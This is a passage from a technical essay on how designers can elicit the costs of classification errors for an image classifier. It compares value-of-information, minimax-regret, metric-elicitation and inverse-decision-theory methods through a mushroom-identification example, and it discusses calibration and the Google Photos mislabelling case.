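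In one of Wang and Boutilier's tests of their method on simulated users, a program had to choose bids for three goods, with 27 possible combinations of bids and 8 outcomes. After 5 questions, its decisions were on average less than 0.1 worse than the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program needed about 20 questions to guarantee a gap that small, so the last 15 or so served mostly to prove that the decision was already good. That proof is worth having when an error could poison somebody, but designers could do without it for most confusions between dog breeds.

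Dropping costs also makes it easier to compute which question to ask. For one of Wang and Boutilier's rules, the computation needed to find the best question grows with the number of utilities (here, costs) multiplied by the square of the number of decisions (here, labels). For one photograph and 1,000 classes, that product is about a trillion. If only four classes are plausible, there are 12 costs and 4 labels, so the product is 192.

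### The same mushroom, four ways

The photograph in the table above also shows how differently the methods use people's time. Suppose a poisoning truly costs 50,000 and a false alarm costs 10. Answering "field mushroom" then has an expected cost of 50.1, and answering "death cap" has an expected cost of 10.0, so the app should answer "death cap". For the value-of-information method, suppose the designers consider every doubling of the poisoning cost equally likely and every value of the false-alarm cost equally likely.

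| Method | What a person answers | Effort needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAL | What a label would cost on this photograph | About 1,000 similar photographs to see one poisoning | The cost matrix, which it never estimates |
| Metric elicitation | Which of two classifiers is better | 36 comparisons, if only the ratio of the two costs is unknown | The ratio, which it puts at 1,023 instead of 5,000 |
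| Value of information | Whether a poisoning costs more than about 12,400 | One question | An expected loss of 0.16 per photograph |
| Minimax regret | Whether a poisoning costs more than 20,000 | One question | Both costs, but no regret |

COAL does badly here because the answer to a query depends on what the photograph shows. Of a thousand such photographs, 999 show an edible mushroom, and the cost of saying "field mushroom" for those is 0 or 1. COAL can learn what a poisoning costs only from the remaining one. COAL also works with costs between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for a cost of 100,000, after 10,000 photographs COAL no longer asks about a label whose cost range is narrower than 1,000, and the whole range for a false alarm is far narrower than that.

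The comparison is a little unfair to COAL, which also learns to recognise mushrooms, while the other methods take the classifier's probabilities as given. Metric elicitation looks better when the costs are closer together, or when a team already has a few finished classifiers and wants to know which trade-off its experts prefer. But for a team with a trained classifier and a mostly empty cost matrix, as Russell describes, value of information and minimax regret are the natural choices, because they ask about the missing entries and stop when the label no longer depends on them.

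### When two answers matter only together

Both of these methods normally estimate how much each question would help if it were the last, then choose the best. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that this can fail when no single answer would change the decision. Every question then has a value of zero, so a system that relies on this calculation asks none of them.

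One example is the earlier photograph with a 2 percent risk of a death cap, whose label changed only when two costs changed together. Suppose the cost of calling a death cap a field mushroom is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000, the cost of calling a field mushroom a death cap is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and the other costs are as before.

| What the designers learn | Expected cost of "field mushroom" | Expected cost of "death cap" | Best label |
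|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110.08 | 18.80 | Death cap |
| A poisoning costs 1,000 | 20.08 | 18.80 | Death cap |
| A false alarm costs 30 | 110.08 | 27.80 | Death cap |
| Both | 20.08 | 27.80 | Field mushroom |

The opposite answers, 10,000 and 10, would make "death cap" an even better choice. Neither answer can change the label by itself, so asking only one of the questions is worth nothing. But there is a one in four chance that the two answers together change the label to "field mushroom", which would save 7.72. Asking both questions is therefore worth 1.93 per photograph, or 1,930 a year if the app receives 1,000 such photographs. If the designers first ask about the cost of a poisoning and learn that it is 10,000, they don't need to ask about false alarms. If they learn that it is 1,000, asking about false alarms becomes worth 3.86 per photograph.

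Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks only one question ahead, but their stopping rule can reveal when this is a problem. The rule uses the expected loss from making the current decision instead of the best decision under complete knowledge of the utilities, not the expected gain from one more answer. In the example, this loss is 1.93, so with a threshold of 0.5 the algorithm should continue, even though no single question appears worth asking. Designers who see this combination know they need to consider several questions at once.

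Wang and Boutilier tested ways of choosing the next question under minimax regret and found that some often stall. One rule chooses the question whose less helpful answer would reduce the maximum regret the most. It stalled within five questions in every run of the three-good auction, when its decisions were still on average 0.3 worse than the best. The same rule would ask no questions about the mushroom above. With ranges of 1,000 to 10,000 for a poisoning and 10 to 30 for a false alarm, the maximum regret of "death cap" is 7.72, and every question has at least one possible answer that leaves it unchanged.

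A rule that averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probability, avoids this. If a poisoning costs more than about 1,400, "death cap" is certainly the best label, so asking whether it does has a good chance of reducing the regret to zero. Wang and Boutilier prove that, under this rule, some question always has a positive expected improvement until the regret reaches zero. In the auction with three goods, the rule reduced the maximum regret to 0.04 after 40 questions. A rule that gave both answers equal weight reached only 0.18, worse than random questions. In a larger auction with four goods, random questions did worse than both rules. These results support the NeurIPS reviewer's request, since a mathematically elegant method can still do worse than random questions.

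Boutilier plans the whole series of questions in advance. He treats the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions over time when some facts are hidden. Here the hidden facts are the person's utilities, or how much they value each outcome. At each step the system can ask another question, at a known cost, or make its decision and stop. Because the plan accounts for later questions, it can include a question that is worth nothing by itself. The model can also allow for wrong answers. Computing the best plan exactly is impractical because the utilities can take any value in a continuous range, so Boutilier uses approximations.

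Looking two questions ahead is a compromise that takes less computation, but with 5,000 possible questions the system would have to consider 5,000 follow-ups to each of the two answers to each question, or 50 million in all. Most of these combinations can't matter. If two costs never affect the choice of label on the same photograph, and learning one reveals nothing about the other, the value of learning both is the sum of their separate values. A photograph with four plausible classes has 12 relevant costs, which form only 66 pairs. Designers can check those pairs on the photographs where the expected loss is high and use the one-question rule for the rest.

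### Where the first estimates come from

Every method that stops asking questions early relies on initial assumptions about the costs. Chajewska and colleagues had data from 51 women, but few teams have similar data for an image classifier's errors. Besides starting from group costs, designers could have a language model draft an estimate and a range for each cost, which would take little of their time even for thousands of pairs.

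A range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide. Suppose a language model gave a range of 100 to 5,000 for the cost of a poisoning, when the true cost is 50,000. For the photograph with a 0.1 percent risk, a minimax-regret system would calculate that "field mushroom" could be at most 0.1 worse than the best label, so it would choose that label without asking anything. Its expected cost would then be about 40 higher than necessary. Value of information fails in the same way, because a distribution that rules out the true cost gives no reason to ask about it. Unreliable probabilities from a language model probably also misled the assistant that Dong and colleagues tested.

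Wang and Boutilier's method uses such estimates more safely. It uses probabilities only to choose the next question, and bases its decisions on the ranges that the user's answers establish. A poor estimate therefore leads to extra questions but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. In one test, the system helped simulated users with similar preferences book flights. When it started with a rough estimate of those preferences, it found the best flight for every user within four questions. Regret still fell quickly when it started with no prior knowledge.

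The designers of a mushroom app could follow the same principle by using a language model's estimates to choose which costs to ask about first, while keeping a wide range for the cost of every poisoning until a person narrows it. They would have to answer some questions about species that turn out to be harmless. They could use the model's estimates unchanged for confusions between edible species, where even a bad estimate does little damage.

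## What can people answer reliably, and can their past decisions answer instead?

Every algorithm for choosing questions depends on the answers being roughly right. A designer may have no idea whether a poisoning is more than 20,000 times as bad as mixing up two edible mushrooms, or may give a different answer the next day. People find some kinds of question much easier than others, but the easiest ones reveal little about the costs. A team can instead infer the costs from decisions people have already made.

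### Five ways to ask about a cost

| Question | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| A number | What does a poisoning cost, in dollars? | One entry of the cost matrix |
| A ratio | How many times as bad as a false alarm is a poisoning? | The ratio of two entries |
| An order | Which is worse, a poisoning or a false alarm? | Whether the ratio is above or below 1 |
| Two classifiers | Which app is better, given its errors on 1,000 photographs? | Whether the ratio is above or below some value |
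| A single case | This mushroom has a 2 percent risk of being a death cap. Should the app call it a field mushroom? | Whether the ratio is above or below 49 |

A numerical cost is the most informative answer people can give but probably the least reliable, which is why metric elicitation doesn't require one. People who give a ratio of costs don't have to choose a unit, but they still have to come up with a number.

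Almost anyone can say which of two errors is worse. Russell's question for designers, about mistaking a person for an animal, requires this kind of comparison. But the answer seldom determines which label the classifier should choose. If a poisoning is worse than a false alarm, the app should reject any mushroom with more than a 50 percent chance of being poisonous, but the designers still don't know what it should do when the chance is 2 percent.

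A choice between two classifiers can narrow the ratio further. Suppose that in 1,000 photographs, one app misses 2 death caps and raises 90 false alarms, while another misses 5 and raises 30. The first leads to 3 fewer poisonings and 60 more false alarms, so anyone who prefers it considers a poisoning more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

A single case works the same way, with the ratio set by the risk in that case. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (2026) uses specific cases to learn a related preference, which is how far people will accept a list of possible labels instead of one. Its experiments suggest that a reasonable number of cases would be enough, but tests with actual users are still to come.

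### What people did when they compared classifiers

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tested metric elicitation on ten people aged 25 to 28, half of whom knew nothing about machine learning. The researchers trained a classifier to diagnose cancer, using half of 699 breast tumour samples, and varied the risk at which it reported cancer. Each participant saw charts of two versions' results per 100 patients and chose the version they would want their doctor to use. The search stopped after halving the range of possible answers five times, which takes at most 15 comparisons. The researchers then checked whether the result predicted the participants' choices between 15 random pairs of versions.

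All ten participants said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier than putting a number on the costs. In the search, the ratio of the cost of a missed cancer to that of a false alarm came out at 6 or 7 for six participants, about 2 for two and 31 for the other two.

 

These ratios predicted between 73 and 100 percent of each participant's later choices, and more than 85 percent for nine of the ten. Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline, and a rough one makes the result less impressive. The later pairs were random, so the two versions in a pair were equally likely to differ by any mix of the two errors. On such pairs, someone with a ratio of 7 would choose the version with fewer total errors, and so higher accuracy, about 80 percent of the time. Ratios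 of 7 and 31 would lead to different choices on only about one pair in 29, so 15 pairs are too few to distinguish them reliably. The search was also coarse for high ratios. For the two participants at 31, it stopped when any ratio between about 20 and 63 was still possible.

Hiranandani, who took part in the research, adds that people took longer when two versions were similar. Some participants also wanted to know the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment, or the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. Without these details, they each had to imagine the consequences of the errors, and some of the spread in their ratios may come from imagining different consequences.

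### Why a rough answer is often enough

A designer can misjudge the ratio of two costs by a good deal and still correctly answer a threshold question, such as whether a poisoning is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a designer's estimate of the ratio is typically off by a factor of about 3 in either direction (a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the ratio's base-10 logarithm). The table shows how this error affects the label for a photograph with a 2 percent risk.

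| True ratio | Chance of a wrong answer | Extra expected cost if wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 27% | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 11% | 3.02 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 19.02 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.003% | 99.02 | 0.003 |

At a ratio of 50, the designer's answer is no better than chance, but both labels lead to almost the same loss. At 5,000, a wrong answer would cause a large loss, but the designer almost never gives one. The average loss is highest at a ratio of around 175, which is close enough to the threshold that the designer still makes mistakes and far enough from it that they matter.

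A designer who gave a number with the same error would get the same label for this photograph, but the threshold question is easier to answer. The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to guess too high as too low, but they often err in one direction when a small risk is involved.

### Described risks and experienced risks

People treat a rare event differently depending on whether they read a description of it or learn about it from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) illustrates it with a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Most people who read this description accept the certain loss, as if the risk were larger than 10 percent, but most people who learn about the options by trying them choose the gamble, as if the risk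 were smaller.

Hertwig and Wulff report a meta-analysis in which the share of people choosing an option differed between the two conditions by an average of 18.7 percentage points when one option was risky and the other safe, and by 7 points when both were risky. Researchers have found similar gaps in medical judgments, and *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found one even when both outcomes of a gamble were equally likely.

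*Experience and rationality under risk* describes two common explanations: people rely on small samples, and they give more weight to recent events. A forager who recalls 20 mushrooms that each had a 2 percent chance of being a death cap has a 67 percent chance of recalling no death caps.

A poisoning is extreme as well as rare, and extreme events are easier to remember. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested whether this cancels out the effect of rarity. Participants repeatedly chose between losing 4 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 40, and saw the result each time. Both options had the same average loss, but by the second half of the experiment people took the gamble 79.1 percent of the time. When the rare bad outcome was winning 0 instead of 40, which was not extreme among that group's choices, they took the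 gamble 91.3 percent of the time. So extremity weakened the effect of rarity but did not remove it, although the participants were playing for small sums rather than risking their lives.

The gap can distort an estimated cost considerably. Someone who considers a poisoning 100 times as bad as a false alarm should reject mushrooms with a risk above 0.99 percent. If they treat every small risk as half its true size, they will accept mushrooms up to 1.98 percent, and the ratio inferred from their choices will be about 50. If they treat risks as twice their true size, the inferred ratio will be about 200. A team could ask the question once with a stated risk and once with a simulated season of foraging, then use the two answers as the ends of a plausible range. With these figures, the right decision would be unclear only for photographs with risks between about 0.5 and 2 percent.

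### Inferring costs from past decisions

Inverse decision theory estimates the costs of a person's errors from the decisions they make under uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell analyse it for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. They scale the costs of the two errors to add up to one, so a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, c is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

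A person who minimises expected cost acts whenever the risk is at least c. An analyst who knows the risk in each past case can therefore estimate c by looking for the risk at which the decisions change. If an expert rejected mushrooms with risks of 3, 2 and 1.2 percent but ate those with risks of 0.8 and 0.3 percent, c lies between 0.008 and 0.012. A poisoning is then about 82 to 124 times as bad as a false alarm.

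Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.2 gives a number of decisions that is enough to estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

number of decisions ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

Here p_c is the density of cases near the threshold, in the sense that at least a share p_c · ε of all cases must have a risk within ε above c, and at least the same share a risk within ε below it. The analyst needs one case from each side. The chance that n cases all miss a given side is at most e^(−n · p_c · ε), so the chance of missing either side is at most twice that. Setting this upper bound equal to δ gives the formula.

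If ε and δ are both 0.05, about 74 decisions are enough when p_c is 1, as it is when risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. When p_c is 0.1, 738 decisions are enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

An error of 0.05 in c is acceptable for a ratio of 7 but too large to be useful for a ratio of 100, where c is only 0.0099. The next table uses a smaller ε for the higher ratios.

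| True ratio | ε | Ratios within ε of the true c | Decisions if p_c = 1 | Decisions if p_c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.05 | 4.7 to 12.3 | 74 | 738 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 66 to 203 | 738 | 7,378 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 6,700 to 20,000 | 73,778 | 737,776 |

Real cases may be more favourable, because many mushrooms carry a small risk. If half of them had risks spread evenly between 0 and 2 percent, p_c would be 25 for the second row, and 30 decisions would be enough.

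The method also works for some people who decide badly. If a doctor is known to look only at blood pressure and heart rate, the analyst can calculate the risk from those two measurements alone and find the threshold as before. The same formula then applies, under a mild technical condition. If the analyst doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the guarantee needs further assumptions, and the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many.

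These theorems rest on assumptions that Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge are often false. The analyst must know how likely each answer was to be right in each case, which analysts rarely do in practice. The person must also minimise expected cost, at least within the rules they consider, and real people may not. Laidlaw and Russell suggest that watching decisions may be more accurate than asking questions, because of the description-experience gap. But people who decide from experience are also biased. An analyst who watched Mason and colleagues' participants would conclude that, to them, losing 40 points was less than ten times as bad as losing 4.

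### What past decisions cannot reveal

If the right answer is always certain, no case is near the threshold and p_c is zero. Then, by Laidlaw and Russell's Corollary 4.12, for any ε below 0.25, every method has some value of c for which its estimate is off by at least ε with a probability of at least one half, however many decisions it uses. A mycologist who is always certain of the species rejects every death cap and keeps every field mushroom, whether she considers a poisoning twice or a million times as bad as a wasted mushroom.

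The costs that designers can't infer from these decisions are the ones that weren't needed to make them, so if an app were as certain as the mycologist, its designers wouldn't need to ask about those costs. Designers can infer the cost of confusing two classes from decisions about cases where the two are hard to tell apart.

A person's past decisions are a poor guide to the costs an app needs when the app faces different cases. The mycologist can smell the mushroom and examine its spores, while the app has only a photograph. Her records may contain no uncertain cases, even though the app has thousands. If she eats a mushroom that the app gives a 2 percent risk, the analyst may conclude that she considers a poisoning less than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. But if her examination had reduced the risk to 0.1 percent, her decision shows only that she considers it less than 999 times as bad.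 To learn the costs the app needs, the designers should watch her decide from photographs alone.

Past decisions are also a slow way to learn about rare confusions. If only one case in 100,000 falls within ε on each side of the threshold, the formula requires about 369,000 decisions. A direct question takes the same half-minute whether the confusion is common or rare. So observation is most useful for frequent, uncertain decisions that people already make, and questions are better for rare errors with serious consequences.

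### Whose costs, and in which circumstances

Russell proposes asking the designers, but users and the people in their photographs bear most of the harm. Google's designers were not the people who found their own pictures in an album titled "Gorillas". A team whose members have never faced that insult could easily set its cost too low.

Asking the public doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) reports a survey of 1,550 adults in Finland about software that screens passengers for terrorists and serious criminals. Each respondent read a scenario involving 200 passengers, saw how many innocent people the system had flagged, and chose between catching more criminals and protecting more innocent people's privacy. From the pooled answers, the researchers estimated that people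 would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9 percent) and about 22 per 200 sea passengers (11.1 percent).

These figures are close to the top of the range respondents saw (1 to 30 false alarms), so they depend partly on the statistical model. They are also very high. The paper's example of a system with 99.9 percent accuracy and 500,000 false alarms a year implies about 500 million passengers, and 12.9 percent of those would be over 64 million people.

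Respondents also didn't seem to trade one error against the other at a fixed rate. The number of criminals caught varied from none to four, but had no detectable effect on how many false alarms people accepted. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' trust in the authorities may explain the high tolerance for false alarms, but also question whether people can account for harm to others. Only 2.1 percent of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, so the survey provides little evidence about the views of people who may have most reason to fear being flagged.

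Even people who answer carefully can disagree by more than measurement error would explain. The ratios from the cancer study imply that eight of the ten participants would want a patient with a 20 percent risk flagged, but only two would want this at 10 percent. Asking each person for more comparisons would not settle which of them the classifier should follow. Designers can work out which thresholds matter, but they should ask the people who would bear each error about those thresholds, and report the disagreement instead of hiding it in an average.

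The right cost can also depend on what the classifier is used for. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a survey about automated decisions, participants favoured the most accurate option for insurance, but for mortgages and jobs they preferred to give up a little accuracy for more protection against manipulation. The survey didn't ask about the costs of particular errors, but it suggests that people may accept a trade-off in one use and not in another.

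Laidlaw and Russell extend their method to costs that depend on a known attribute of the input. The analyst splits the past decisions by that attribute and estimates c separately for each group. Each group needs enough decisions, so five equally common groups with the same p_c require about five times as many in total. A difference in c between groups may be justified, as it is between foragers and walkers, or it may reveal discrimination. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a doctor who applies different costs to patients with and without insurance, and an app that used those costs would discriminate in the same way.

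Designers can sometimes ask users an easy factual question instead of a hard one about costs. Suppose one user in ten is a forager, for whom mistaking a death cap for a field mushroom costs 100, and for everyone else the same error costs 1. If the app can't tell the two groups apart, it has to use the average cost, 10.9. At a 2 percent risk that the mushroom is a death cap, it then shows everybody "field mushroom", at an average expected cost of 0.218. If it first asks users whether they plan to eat the mushroom, and they answer truthfully, it can show "death cap" to the foragers and "field mushroom" to the rest. The average expected cost falls to 0.116, and users don't have to judge on the spot how bad a poisoning would be.

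## What if the classifier misjudges which classes it confuses?

So far, the designers have used the classifier's own probabilities to decide which costs to ask about, since both the switching value and the value of information depend on the posterior probability p(j|x). If the classifier's estimate of this probability is far too low, the designers may skip a cost that should have changed the label, however accurately they specify the others.

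A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the photographs that the mushroom app gives a 2 percent chance of showing a death cap, about 2 percent should show one. An overconfident classifier gives its most probable class too high a probability, which leaves too little for the others.

Suppose the app reports a risk of 0.001 for each photograph in a group, but 2 percent of them show death caps. As before, a false alarm costs 1, and the designers think c, the cost of missing a death cap, is equally likely to be 1 or 100. At a risk of 0.001, the label would change only if c were above 999, so asking about c appears to be worth nothing. At the true risk of 0.02, knowing c would reduce the expected cost by 0.48 per photograph.

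Asking the question anyway would not solve the problem, as the true average costs show.

| What the designers correct | Label if c = 1 | Label if c = 100 | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Field mushroom | Field mushroom | 1.01 |
| Only the cost | Field mushroom | Field mushroom | 1.01 |
| Only the probability | Death cap | Death cap | 0.98 |
| Both | Field mushroom | Death cap | 0.50 |

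Even after the designers learn that c is 100, the app keeps the label "field mushroom", because 100 is still below 999. If they set the cost of a poisoning at 10,000 instead, the app would reject these mushrooms even at a reported risk of 0.001. Rough cost estimates for the worst errors therefore give some protection against bad probabilities, and designers should ask about those errors whatever probabilities the classifier reports.

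Underconfidence is less dangerous in a mushroom app. If the app reports a risk of 0.02 when the true risk is 0.001, the designers work on a question that doesn't matter and foragers throw away good mushrooms, but nobody gets poisoned as a result.

### How well calibrated are image classifiers?

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort test photographs into bins by the probability the classifier gave its predicted class, compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps.

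In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older and three newer network designs on ImageNet. The older networks tended to be overconfident, as earlier studies had found, but the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a newer design, classified 86.2 percent of photographs correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8 percent and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. A team that replaces its network with a more accurate one may therefore get worse-calibrated probabilities.

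An ECE can also be low when a small but important probability is badly wrong, because it covers only the class that the network predicts. In the death-cap example, the app gives "field mushroom" a probability of 0.999 when it should give 0.98. If every photograph had this error, the ECE would be 0.019, about the same as for ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer after a standard correction, yet the app's estimate of the death-cap risk would be too low by a factor of 20. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors over all classes, would rise by less than 0.001. To find the error, the designers would have to look at photographs with a reported death-cap risk of about 0.001 and count the death caps.

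Risk estimates that are accurate on average can still be far off for some users. Suppose the app reports a risk of 0.1 percent for each of 100,000 photographs, and exactly 100 of them show death caps. Suppose also that 2,000 of the photographs, including 40 of those showing death caps, come from a region with few examples in the training data. The risk is then 2 percent in that region and about 0.06 percent elsewhere. The app is perfectly calibrated overall at this level of risk, but it understates the risk in that region by a factor of 20.

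Some public tests suggest that image classifiers make errors of this kind with skin colour. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, reports experiments by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. AlgorithmWatch darkened the skin of cartoon characters and submitted the pictures to Google Vision, an online labelling service. In most cases, this was enough for the service to label the character an animal instead of a human. In an earlier test, the service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand "tool" after someone lightened the skin. If Google applied the same decision rule to both versions, the difference came from the scores. These tests used few pictures and revealed only labels, so they cannot show how far the probabilities were off.

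### What recalibration can fix

Temperature scaling is the simplest common remedy. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant T, fitted on a set of labelled photographs, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two classes, a T of about 1.77 raises a reported risk of 0.001 to 0.02. "Field mushroom" remains the most probable class, so the app is no more accurate, but at c = 100 the label with the lowest expected cost is now "death cap".

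In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Isotonic regression and splines, which are more flexible, reduced it further. But the benefit shrank on artificially degraded photographs, such as those with added noise or blur. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of degradation and by 0.034 at the highest. A likely reason is that degraded photographs raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, which partly cancels out the newer networks' underconfidence. Recalibrating on undegraded photographs removes that underconfidence beforehand, so the network ends up overconfident on degraded ones.

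*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison for an app that is gaining new users. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as photographs from new places and medical images from different scanners and populations. Networks that started from foundation models, which other teams had already trained on very large datasets, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Averaging the probabilities of several networks helped further, especially when the researchers calibrated each network first. For a single network, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for calibration worked best. Methods designed for changed data did not necessarily beat simpler ones.

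Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on familiar data. A mushroom app that is about to launch in new countries should probably accept some loss of calibration on familiar data, since overconfidence about an unfamiliar mushroom can be fatal. Results from other kinds of images are only a rough guide. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks of every generation were consistently better calibrated than transformers, so a design that does well on ImageNet may not do well on mushrooms.

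A single temperature for all photographs cannot correct an error that affects only one region. In the example with 100,000 photographs, a T of 1.77 would correct the app's risk estimates for the 2,000 from the neglected region but make them over 30 times too high for the other 98,000. The designers could instead calibrate the app separately for each region or collect more training photographs from regions that have too few.

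Until they have done so, the designers can repeat the test for confusable pairs with more pessimistic probabilities. If their checks have found risks that were 20 times too low, they can multiply the reported odds of a death cap by 20. A reported risk of 0.001 then gives a threshold for c of about 50 instead of 999. Since 50 lies between 1 and 100, the designers will know to ask which of those values c is closer to.

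### Was Google Photos confidently wrong?

Russell blames the Google Photos error on a loss function that assigned equal costs to all misclassifications. The two former employees who spoke to The New York Times blamed a shortage of photographs of Black people in the training data, which would have made the classifier's probabilities wrong. Both explanations could be true, but whether better costs would have prevented the error depends on the probability that the app gave to "person".

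Suppose that the app divided its probability between "person" and "gorilla", and that failing to label a real gorilla costs 1.

| Reported probability of "person" | The app withholds "gorilla" only if calling a person a gorilla costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 |

If the classifier had given the error a probability of 0.20, almost any reasonable cost table would have prevented the label from being published. At 0.0001, even designers who considered the error 1,000 times as bad as missing a gorilla would have published the label. If they had been sure that the cost was no higher than that, a system that asks only about confusable pairs would never have asked them about this error.

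The public evidence suggests that the probability of "person" was low but doesn't show how low. According to Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015), Google's quick fix removed the gorilla label from the photograph of Alciné and his friend, but the app still did not identify them as people. But an app might need a probability of 50 percent to display "person", while 1 percent would be enough for a cost of 100 to block "gorilla". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the first fix did not work, and Google then dropped the label altogether. The same report quotes Alciné as saying the error occurred only in his photographs with this one friend.

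The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) quotes Yonatan Zunger, then Google's chief architect of social products, as saying that obscured faces can cause such problems and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He said the system used to tag people of all races as dogs for similar reasons. Google was working on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and on a list of words to be careful about in photographs of people. Better recognition would correct the probabilities, while caution about certain words works like a higher cost. Like a cost table, this caution helps only when the app detects that a photograph may show people.

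An essay attributed to a former Google engineer disputes part of the training-data explanation. According to the essay, the training photographs included people of all races, and the system also labelled white people as dogs and seals. The essay adds that the usual standards for a good photograph favour white faces, so a collection could include many Black people and still show them badly. It gives no counts of photographs and no error rates for either group. The writer's job at Google, as others describe it, matches Zunger's, so this may not be an independent account.

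There is more evidence for faulty recognition than for equal error costs. Zunger and the former employees had worked at Google and described problems with recognition, while Russell inferred the loss function from common practice. But none of them gives the app's scores for Alciné's photographs, so it is unknown whether a better cost table would have prevented the label. Kayser-Bril argues that nobody can identify the precise causes of such errors without an independent audit. To settle this case, an auditor would need those scores, the make-up of the training data and the loss function.

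Tests before release can catch an error even when the classifier is confidently wrong. The former employees told The New York Times that Google had not asked enough staff to try the feature. Years later, according to someone who worked there, internal tests showed that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company fixed the problem before customers could use the feature. The designers of a photo app could likewise test it on many photographs of the people an error would hurt most and check the score for "person" on each.

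### What happens when costs enter training

Building costs into training creates a circular problem, because the costs change the probabilities that the network learns to output, and designers use those probabilities to decide which costs to ask about.

The change has a simple form when each true class j has a weight w(j) that multiplies the training loss on its examples. A network that minimises the weighted loss exactly will report

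w(j) · p(j|x) / Σₖ w(k) · p(k|x)

instead of p(j|x). If death caps have a weight of 99 and field mushrooms a weight of 1, a true risk of 0.02 becomes a reported risk of 0.67. Designers who mistook this for a probability would calculate a threshold for c of about 0.5, when the real one is 49. Since a poisoning is obviously worse than half a false alarm, they would see no reason to ask about c. If they also applied a cost of 99 when choosing the label, they would count the same cost twice, and the app would reject any mushroom with a true risk above about 1 in 9,800.

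Designers can recover the true probabilities by dividing out the weights, but only if the network has learned as much as it would have without them. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this on deep neural networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays and on transformers that classify small photographs. In most of the tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one version of each network with the weights and another without them, then adjusted the second version's probabilities using the formula above. They evaluated both versions on the same weighted loss, which training with weights is meant to minimise.

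| Class with extra weight | Loss with weights in training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Collapsed lung (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Every class, by rarity (X-ray) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cat (10 classes of photograph) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
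| Maple tree (100 classes of photograph) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. In every test except infiltration, the worst run that applied the weights after training had a lower loss than the best run that applied them during training. The final labels improved less, because a label changes only when a probability crosses a threshold. Their value, scored with the same weights, rose by 5.8 percent for pneumonia and 0.9 percent for maple trees, and stayed the same for infiltration and enlarged hearts. The adjustment after training is essential, because models trained without weights did much worse on the weighted loss than models trained with them when their probabilities were left unadjusted.

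Autor and colleagues explain the result in terms of incentives. During training, the network has to learn to tell the classes apart and choose what to report. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the ideal report is 0.96 for an X-ray with a true probability of 0.2 and 0.997 for one with 0.8. Because the two reports are nearly the same, learning what distinguishes the X-rays reduces the network's training loss very little.

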